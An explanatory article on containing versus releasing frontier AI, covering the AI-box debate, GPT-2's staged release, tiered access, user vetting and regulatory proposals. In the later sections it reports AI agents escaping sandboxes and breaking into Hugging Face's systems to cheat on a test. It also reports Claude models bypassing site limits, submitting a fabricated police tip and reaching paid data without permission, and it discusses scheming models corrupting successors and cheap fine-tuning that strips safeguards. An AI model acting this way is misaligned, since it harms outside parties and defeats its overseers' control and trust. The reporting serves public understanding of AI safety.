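# Containing or Releasing Advanced AI: Who Should Get Access, and Should Global Standards Come First?

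## What "keeping AI in the box" means, and how the dispute began

Companies that build powerful AI models decide who gets to use them. They can keep a model for their own staff, admit vetted customers, sell access to anybody, or publish the model for anyone to download and change. People disagree about which of these options the law, or the developers' own rules, should permit for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They also disagree about whether wide deployment, meaning availability to the general public, should wait until the main AI powers apply the same tests and duties to such models. "Keep it in the box" is the usual shorthand for caution in this debate. Writers on AI were already talking about an "AI box" in 2002, and people now use the phrase for two different things.

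### Models, weights and access

The American developer OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 in February 2019. A model of this kind is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the function again, producing a page of prose after a few hundred rounds. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what the function computes. People also call them parameters when counting them, and the full GPT-2 has 1.5 billion.

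Training sets the weights, which start out as random numbers. A program runs the model on a passage of real text, checks which word came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that word more probable. If p is the probability the model gave to the true next word, the program is lowering −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The program then moves on to the next passage. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Nobody wrote grammar or facts about Brexit into the model, and whatever it can do is stored in the weights.

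An expensive training run produces a file. At four bytes per number, GPT-2's weights take up about six gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Anyone who has that file and a fairly short program to run it has the model. They can also train it further on text they choose, which is called fine-tuning and costs much less than the original training. Fine-tuning can undo behaviors that the developer trained in, such as refusing certain requests.

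Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights, and users send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The developer can read the traffic, refuse a request, ban an account or withdraw the service. Safeguards are measures against misuse, including filters, monitoring, bans and trained refusals. Restricted access, which companies tend to call "trusted access", is hosted access offered only to vetted users, such as security teams or licensed laboratories. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The model need not be open source in the programmer's sense, since the developer may keep the training data and code private.

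A hosted model can become open-weight through a leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022. It planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the launch, as Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Two meanings of the box

Confinement limits which networks, tools, data and other computers the AI system itself can reach. Access restriction limits which people and organisations can use the model or hold its weights. People use "containment" loosely for either or both, which causes a good deal of confusion when a speaker means one and a listener assumes the other.

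A model can be tightly confined and still be widely used. In March 2024, OpenAI (2024) said its free chatbot had hundreds of millions of daily users. That chatbot could do very little besides reply in text, and it could not browse the web or run programs.

The reverse case would be an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) that only a few dozen engineers inside a laboratory may use, but whose internet connection lets it reach almost anything. Something similar happened in 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into outside systems.

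When a company has not released a model, the public therefore knows who can use it but not which systems the model can access. Vetting customers does not stop a model from breaking out of a test environment, and a customer can still ask for phishing emails however well that environment is sealed.

### Four decisions

A developer also faces four decisions that people in the debate often treat as one: whether to train a model, use it inside the company, offer outsiders hosted access, or publish the weights.

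Which of these steps matters most depends on what a person fears. Someone who thinks a capable enough system might act against its makers has reason to object when the company trains the model, or at the latest when it starts relying on the model internally. Someone worried about fraudsters has reason to object only once the company offers hosted access, and more reason if it publishes the model, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Someone who fears that a few firms will end up with too much power should be most alarmed by a company that trains a model and uses it privately without giving anyone else access.

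Evidence about one decision is also a poor guide to another. If a chatbot has done little visible harm behind filters and account bans, we have some evidence about hosted access but little about what would happen if people ran the same weights without the filters.

GPT-2 shows how the answers can differ for a single model. In February 2019, OpenAI had trained the full version and was studying it in-house, but refused to publish its weights. By May it was sharing the larger versions with selected partners. By November it had published every version, including the largest. It had not run a public hosted service for the model before then.

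### Boxing a superintelligence

The idea of confining AI began with machines that did not yet exist. The proposal was to run any AI much cleverer than its makers on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to a human operator, until everyone was sure it was safe. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge rejected this idea as early as 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He thought that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free.

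Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, turned the objection into a wager in 2002. He reasoned that a box is only useful if somebody reads what comes out of it, and that this reader can either open the box or influence someone who can. A mind that thinks faster and better than a human could probably find words that would change the reader's mind, so the box is only as secure as the person guarding it. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the AI could persuade the reader, and people kept telling Yudkowsky that they could simply go on saying no.

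Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private text chat of at least two hours, against a gatekeeper who could decide in advance never to give in. If the gatekeeper held out, Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. The rules he wrote down afterwards banned real-world bribes and threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words by accident did not count. The gatekeeper had to keep talking but did not have to justify refusing. Neither player could reveal what they had said. Yudkowsky won both games. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported playing three more games for higher stakes, after people had offered him thousands of dollars. He stopped playing after winning one of these and losing two.

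Three wins in five games is weak evidence, especially with secret transcripts and volunteer opponents, and Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". They still count against the claim that a firm resolution is always enough, since it failed against an ordinary human who could only type. No contest between two humans can settle how a far more capable system would fare.

In the rules, Yudkowsky mentions a gatekeeper who lets the AI send arbitrary requests for web pages, as an example of a mistake that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose". Commercial assistants now routinely fetch web pages, and companies sell this as a feature, so almost no product on the market is kept in the strict box of 2002.

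*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, gave the proposal a more academic treatment. It examined methods of controlling an "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. People act on answers, so a system with goals of its own could pursue them by slanting its answers. Bostrom later suggested that building several slightly different oracles, and showing people only the answers on which all the oracles agreed, would reduce the problem slightly. He and others came to regard confinement as a supplement to giving the system acceptable goals. Tighter confinement also makes a system less useful.

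### From open source to GPT-2

The dispute over access began among people who were used to sharing their work. Programmers had shared source code for decades, and AI researchers had come to do the same. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom observed that staff at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences, sometimes with the code. Generosity was part of the reason, but firms also had to allow publication to hire good researchers, who want to publish because it builds their reputations.

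OpenAI made this culture a founding promise. When it announced itself as a non-profit in December 2015, it wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible", and that it would share any patents with the world and strongly encourage its researchers to publish (OpenAI, 2015). Elon Musk, one of its two co-chairs, argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI is to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group has powers that everyone else lacks (quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*). Advocates of open weights still make this argument.

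Doubts about openness arose within weeks. In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, sent an email passing on a blog post's concern that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, and AI improved very suddenly once built, open publication would help whoever had the most hardware and the fewest scruples. He wrote that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the technology came closer. He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI, and thought it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 while defending itself against a lawsuit from Musk, so it had good reason to choose emails that helped its case. Still, the date of Sutskever's message shows that OpenAI's leaders privately qualified the founding promise almost from the start.

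Outside OpenAI, people who worried about AI safety were split. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, described one camp that feared a single company building a general AI and choosing its values, and another that feared the consequences of giving such a system to everybody. She argued for a compromise in which developers decide item by item what to release. For example, a developer might publish the code that specifies a system's goals and hold back the code that makes it good at achieving them. Bostrom likewise treated openness as having many dimensions. He expected more openness to be beneficial in the short run, and recognized that it could make a monopoly less likely. He worried about the later stage, when openness could keep competitors so close together that anyone who stopped for a safety measure that takes time may lose the race, so nobody would stop. His abstract lists openness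 about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, but doesn't mention trained weights, which people now argue about.

The dispute began with GPT-2. OpenAI had warned in its 2018 charter that it expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, and about ten months later it acted on that warning. When it announced the model in February 2019, it listed four possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abusive or fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It released a small version but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the data. It admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and that some researchers could reproduce the model anyway. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many groups did so at first and give the field time to discuss the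 issue.

There was no timetable yet, only a promise to discuss the matter again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, the switch to a "staged release" came in May. In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and observes what happens between them.

| 2019 | Size published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A technical paper and code for generating text |
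| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models between organisations |
| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | A detector for GPT-2's own text |

Research partners meanwhile tested these fears and confirmed some of them. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University study found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies, including jihadist Islamism and white supremacy. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI decided to publish the full model partly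 because its text was only slightly more credible than the 774-million-parameter version's. In November, the company reported that readers had given them credibility scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10, respectively.

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report that they monitored public websites and anonymous forums. They found some discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical understanding, which had declined by mid-May. They found no clear sharing of malicious code. They also acknowledged that this kind of search would not detect state-backed groups and other skilled attackers, whom they judged the most likely to have the means and the motive.

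This is weak support for any general lesson. The model's makers looked for the harm themselves, and they published the finding together with the full model, so it cannot cover what anyone did with that model after its release. It is also unclear how much the delay achieved. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. A student in Munich planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers, while a group from Brown University went ahead. In 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the worries had turned out to be overblown. The Decoder reports that he also credited the episode with giving rise to "iterative deployment", the company's practice of releasing models in succession and learning from their use. He is probably right about GPT-2, which usually needed a few tries to produce a good sample and sometimes made errors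 such as describing fires burning under water. But his company sells access to its models, and the ones now in dispute are far more capable.

In 2023, people who feared that an advanced AI could not be contained and people who feared that anyone could get a copy of one began arguing about the same products. In February, Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and copies were circulating publicly within about a week. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In July, Meta published Llama 2 for almost anyone to download, including businesses.

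### The positions today

Those who favour openness by default would publish a model's weights unless someone shows that doing so would cause a specific and serious harm. A prominent advocate is Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models. Others would release models in tiers, widening access as testing and experience allow. OpenAI, which earns its money from hosted access, is in this group, and in its 2026 principles it foresees periods when it may have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". A stricter group would keep the most capable models from the public until binding standards exist. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute comes close to this position when he compares AI with medicines, which a company may sell only after satisfying a regulator, though his institute also campaigns against building superintelligence for now. Others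 think such systems should not be built yet, even boxed. The best known of them is Yudkowsky, who with Nate Soares called for an international halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

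## Degrees of release between secrecy and free download

Releasing AI in tiers requires options between a secret model and a free download, and developers already use several. In 2023 Irene Solaiman arranged them on a gradient from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published in full, with each step giving up some control for more openness. A year earlier Toby Shevlane had coined the term "structured access" for the middle of that range, where people use a model through an interface that the developer controls. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, build on both ideas and stress that a developer's controls over a hosted model do not cover downloaded copies.

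| Degree of release | What the developer can still do | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Monitor staff, change the model, delete it | Nothing, unless the developer invites them to test it |
| Restricted access | Check applicants, log use, refuse, ban, patch, withdraw | Vetted users can do work that the public version refuses |
| Public hosted access | Log, refuse, ban, patch, withdraw, usually without knowing much about the users | Anyone can use the model and test its behaviour from outside |
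| Hosted fine-tuning | All of the above, plus inspect the customer's training examples and delete the altered version | Customers can adapt the model but cannot take it away |
| Gated download | Choose who gets the file, set contract terms, sue | Approved recipients can examine, alter and privately run the model, and keep it |
| Open weights | Set licence terms, publish a better version | Anyone with the hardware can do the same |
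| Full publication, with data and code | The same as for open weights | Anyone can also check what went into the model and try to rebuild it |

These steps differ greatly in size. Moving from restricted to public hosted access may add millions of users, but the developer can reverse it in an afternoon, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

In hosted fine-tuning, a customer uploads examples and the developer trains a private version of the model on them, which stays on the developer's servers. Customers can use this service to remove safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues did so with a closed model. They also cite Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model, which has open weights, for less than $200 of computing. The company hosting the closed model could still find and delete the altered version,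 though only if it was looking, while Meta could do nothing about the altered Llama.

A gated download requires people to register or sign something before they get the file, but a single recipient can still leak it, as happened with Meta's first Llama model.

Open weights give outsiders things that no hosted service can. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and a researcher can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. Users of a hosted model have to trust that they are getting what the developer claims to provide. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a covert measure that made it less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier model. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* notes that users got no notice when this happened.

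*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), treats openness as a matter of degree. Even a model that anyone can download under a fully open licence can be unusable for people who lack the computing power and skills to run it.

Full publication adds the training data and code, which most "open" releases leave out. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can rebuild the model from scratch without them. They also doubt that licences do much to prevent misuse, since Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open-weight models even though the licence prohibited it.

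### How a company vets its users

Restricted access depends on a company's ability to tell good users from bad ones. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the company's procedure for security work in unusual detail. To prove their identity, individuals need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work and choose one of three levels.

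"Defense Access" covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real, and individuals can apply for it. "Red Team Access" is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses, and it allows them to develop exploits (working methods of attack). "Specialized Access" is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfer systems, and Anthropic reviews each of these applications together with the US government. Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, though demand has made the latter take longer.

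Approval relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards. A red team that asks about biological viruses gets the same refusals as everyone else, and Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at every level. The two higher levels have limits of 75 and 25 users. If a customer of Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its limit, all of its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it removes someone.

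Anthropic also keeps records of what approved users do, by default for 30 days, to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Customers that already have an exemption from data retention can keep it for internal work. The exemption makes commercial sense, since banks and hospitals may be legally unable to leave their data with a supplier, but without those records Anthropic is less able to detect misuse and withdraw access.

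OpenAI's restricted biology programme similarly asks applicants for a verifiable identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

### Where vetting goes wrong

An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a penetration tester, but not what they intend to do with access. Anthropic also relies on organisations to attest to their own security controls. Some bad applicants will presumably get through, and a reviewer who tries to stop them all will turn away many honest ones.

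In an invented example, 10,000 people apply for access to a model and 20 of them intend harm. If reviewers reject 90% of the 20 and 5% of everyone else, they admit two attackers and turn away 499 honest applicants. Stricter checks would admit fewer attackers but turn away more honest applicants. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much damage two people could do with the model, so it makes sense to have several levels of access.

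Shared access is harder to prevent than false names. Anthropic's limits on users and its expiring API keys (passwords for software) should help at the upper levels, but on its Team plans approval extends to every user in the organisation, whatever their job. By April 2026, unauthorised people had reportedly got into Claude Mythos, then open to a small group of partners, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, summarising a TIME article.

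The people whom vetting excludes are easier to identify. A small testing firm without a recognised credential must show that it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers, and has done recent work for clients. A tester who works alone can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled. Whole professions may also have to wait. As of August 2026, Anthropic still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to its weaker Opus models while it worked on an access programme with the US government.

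Access is harder to get outside the United States. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, although Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises expansion to international partners as quickly as possible. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, told TIME that it is harder to define a "legitimate" researcher outside American institutions. For example, a reviewer in San Francisco knows Johns Hopkins but may not know a good laboratory in Dhaka.

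The companies doing the vetting also profit from it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access, and points out that selective access lets both companies sell capabilities they consider too dangerous for the public. A security firm with the best model can offer services that its rivals can't, so a wrongly rejected applicant may lose customers as well as a research tool. The companies' safety concerns may be sincere, but their financial interest is a reason for someone other than the seller to hear appeals.

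### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is for all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for users who pass vetting. Both cost $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $40 per million output tokens, so customers can't pay more to have the safeguards relaxed.

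The difference between the products comes from classifiers, programs that check whether a request falls into a risky category. If someone asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit, a classifier catches the request and a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. For most biology research, the substitute is Opus 5. On other work, Fable and Mythos are nearly indistinguishable. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific work by AI agents, and attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

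An option between the two is to limit the model to one defensive job. Business customers who haven't been vetted can use Mythos inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether someone has fixed them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). They benefit from a more permissive model but can't ask it for whatever they like, which avoids much of the difficulty of judging their intentions.

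Anthropic can also change which uses each product allows without publishing anything. Fable 5.1 let the public look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 had blocked, but it still blocked writing exploits for them. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool with Fable 5.1, and a further drop of about 60% with Fable 5.2. If the two figures measure the same thing, interventions have fallen to roughly a sixth of their original rate. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before, but it has an obvious interest in saying so, because needless blocks annoy paying customers.

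The arrangement depends on the classifiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing before the June launch failed to produce a universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats all the safeguards. That is decent evidence, but an attacker may need only a trick that works for one task. Andrew Rubin, who runs the security company Illumio and sells defences against such attackers, objected in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* that limits at the interface leave the capability untouched, and that attackers will go straight for it. He is right that the limits would not stop anyone who stole the weights, but most criminals only have the interface, and for them the limits are a real obstacle.

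### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

The Chinese developer Z.ai briefly restricted access to GLM-5.3 before releasing its weights openly. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Selected security partners got access in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai released the weights on 28 August.

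Z.ai made the public wait two weeks to run GLM-5.3 privately and modify it. It was already selling hosted access to the model, with subscriptions from $18 a month, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). During the wait, the company also published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence.

This order was sensible because Z.ai could correct a hosted model but not a downloaded one. But the same cheap fine-tuning that removed Llama 2's refusals could also remove any that Z.ai trained into the model during those two weeks. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

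Z.ai kept some legal control. According to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*, the licence requires certain large companies that host the model for others to pass a Z.ai security review. Hardware is another obstacle, at least for amateurs. Cornelißen (2026) puts the minimum at 217 gigabytes in *GLM-5.3*. Neither obstacle would stop a well-funded criminal group, which can rent the machines and ignore the licence.

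### Proposals to make tiers compulsory

Anthropic and Z.ai each chose their own arrangement, but Toh and Jain propose that regulators or an independent standards body assign every AI system to one of three tiers. Anyone could use systems for learning, even anonymously. Systems for "exploration", such as research and business development, would require more identification as they became more capable. Frontier systems would be available only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public download.

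The scheme assigns a system a tier for each of four factors: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The system then goes into the highest of those tiers. A moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision would therefore go into the top tier.

Applied strictly, this rule would have prohibited the public release of GLM-5.3's weights if regulators had judged the model to be near the frontier. It would also call into question the availability of Fable, which anyone with a paid plan can use. Regulators would have to decide whether a frontier model behind filters counts as a less capable system, and their decision would determine whether most commercial AI could stay publicly available.

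Özcan and colleagues would let a developer publish a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that the developer can mitigate the risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, the reverse of what advocates of openness by default prefer. Deciding what to test is difficult because people soon modify a released model, and nobody has evaluated the modified versions. Toh and Jain therefore want assessors to check whether safeguards survive deliberate attempts to remove them. A model would fail if its safeguards could be removed for a few hundred dollars.

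### Secret weights and hundreds of millions of users

If a model's weights are secret but hundreds of millions of people use it, the weights are contained unless someone steals them, but use of the model is not. What users can get out of it depends on the safeguards. With 300 million users, a bypass that only one person in a million finds is still available to 300 people, who can tell others.

Developers can also copy some of a model's capability by training their own model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, using thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic has a commercial reason to object, since distillation helps its competitors. Still, the resulting model may have few safeguards, and Anthropic can't withdraw it.

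The best argument for calling such a model contained is that its developer can switch it off. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026, after a US order barred foreign nationals from them, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). A publisher of open weights could not have complied with that order.

Fable had been on sale for three days, so few customers can have built much on it. Switching off a service that hundreds of millions of people rely on for their work would be far more disruptive, and a company might hesitate for days over evidence that would have led it to suspend a new model within an hour.

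## Why an unreleased model is not necessarily a contained one

An unreleased model can still do serious harm outside the company, though people who want to contain powerful AI often assume it can't. It may be able to affect the world other than through its users, and those users may not all be careful and honest employees. Keeping a model unreleased does make it easier to contain in some ways. No customer depends on it, so the company can switch it off without upsetting anyone, and the public can't try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

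A company may fail to contain a model even if it never releases it. An AI agent may reach outside systems by itself during a test, or somebody may steal the weights. An employee may misuse the model, or the company may give it important work that nobody checks. The events of 2026 provide good evidence of agents reaching outside systems and some evidence of poor supervision. Much less public evidence exists about stolen weights or misuse by staff.

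### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the models got past these controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

Keeping a model unreleased did not protect Hugging Face from it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity in the incident to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model that played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) first called the research model "pre-release", but said a week later that it had never intended to release the model.

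The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data, as well as credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application that a customer was running on another cloud service, and took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said its products and customer data were unaffected.

The agents did all this to cheat on a test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Many agents had found the right answer days earlier, but carried on because they wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got it. So an agent can attack a stranger's computers without a hostile goal, and may need only an impossible task and a strong tendency not to give up.

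Unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's games, which had to talk its way past a gatekeeper, these agents didn't have to persuade anyone. OpenAI's automated monitors weren't running on the tests. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers get, partly to measure the models' full ability to attack, so the unreleased model ran with weaker safeguards than the public ones. OpenAI later found that the usual ChatGPT set-up and instructions could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

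OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it had learned from the incident. An alert is also only useful if it reaches someone who acts on it. One OpenAI team had noticed unapproved internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand what had been happening. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert led the company to its own agents.

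OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model and cut off researchers' access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. It expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

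### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models, including an internal research test model, had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, which happened in January but went undiscovered until August.

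Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged. The result suggests that such incidents are very rare per run, but a company that runs its models hundreds of millions of times will still see some.

Anthropic's four incidents should be easier to prevent than OpenAI's. An outside evaluator mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet while telling Claude it had no access, an error that better checks could fix. OpenAI's models defeated a sandbox that the company had tested and believed to be sealed. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that computer security will take years to become strong enough for robust containment, and that AI is improving much faster. The centre campaigns on AI risks, but the July incident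 supports its concern. However, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandboxes in recent internal tests.

In October, Anthropic disclosed some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and obtained data that normally required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact".

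In one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to make up example tasks and perform them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a tip about an unsolved murder on a Philadelphia police site. The tip claimed that the sender had seen someone matching the description nearby, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The site marked the tip as spam and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

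One case involved Haiku 4.5, a small model that anyone could already use, and another involved an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form. In both cases, Anthropic was using a model connected to real websites without enough supervision, and whether the model had been released mattered little.

Anthropic called most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The company is changing its training and has turned off internet access in all internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring catches such behaviour. The shutoff would not have covered one case, in which Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying while a company researcher was using it for ordinary work rather than testing it.

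### Theft and misuse by staff

Someone who steals a model's weights is as free of the developer's control as someone who downloads an open-weight model. The public may not know about the theft, whereas after an open release, defenders at least know what attackers have. An unreleased model may also be a more tempting target, because nobody can buy anything as good.

Keeping a model internal probably does make theft harder, since the weights need to be on fewer machines, but those machines still need protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company concluded in April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding weights and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and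 privacy. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which should help against both thieves and escaping agents. Because this is the company's description of its own work, it is poor evidence that a capable intelligence agency would fail to steal the weights, though it is good evidence that Anthropic takes theft seriously.

Employees can misuse a model without stealing anything. Developers need versions without the usual protections for testing, and some employees may have access to them. Anthropic sometimes uses "helpful-only" models, which lack the safety training of its products, so someone with access to one wouldn't need a jailbreak.

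After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most internal use of frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. These should prevent careless mistakes, but an employee who means harm may know how the controls work. A company that requires photo ID from outside security testers has at least as much reason to log what its own staff do.

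### Unsupervised work inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it, and predicts that some of the most advanced systems might only ever be used inside the company. Anthropic had such a model by August 2026. Its risk report said that staff used an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so this doesn't necessarily mean it was withholding its best product.

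Stix and colleagues worry most about companies using such models to do AI research. Suppose a company lets a model write the code and prepare the data used to train its successor. The model produces more than people can review, so they check less of it. If the model is "scheming", meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers don't share, it could then influence the next model or weaken the tools meant to catch it. The successor then does even more of the work, and the problem may grow even if the company never releases a model.

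Parts of this story are already familiar. Model 2 was doing the kind of work the story involves, and Anthropic admits that in spring 2026 it was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Human reviewers also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms. In its August report, Anthropic was less confident about Model 2 than it had been about other models in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low".

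The story's central step, a model deliberately corrupting its successor, is still a hypothesis. The July agents aren't an example, because they were cheating on a test. They also discussed the break-in openly in their written reasoning, which is why OpenAI thinks monitoring would have caught them.

### The debate among staff

By November, employees were debating whether some future models should ever leave the company. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources saw a rapidly widening gap between what AI can do and what people can control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that employees debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use and whether to continue training new ones. Some insiders thought the problems were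 fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

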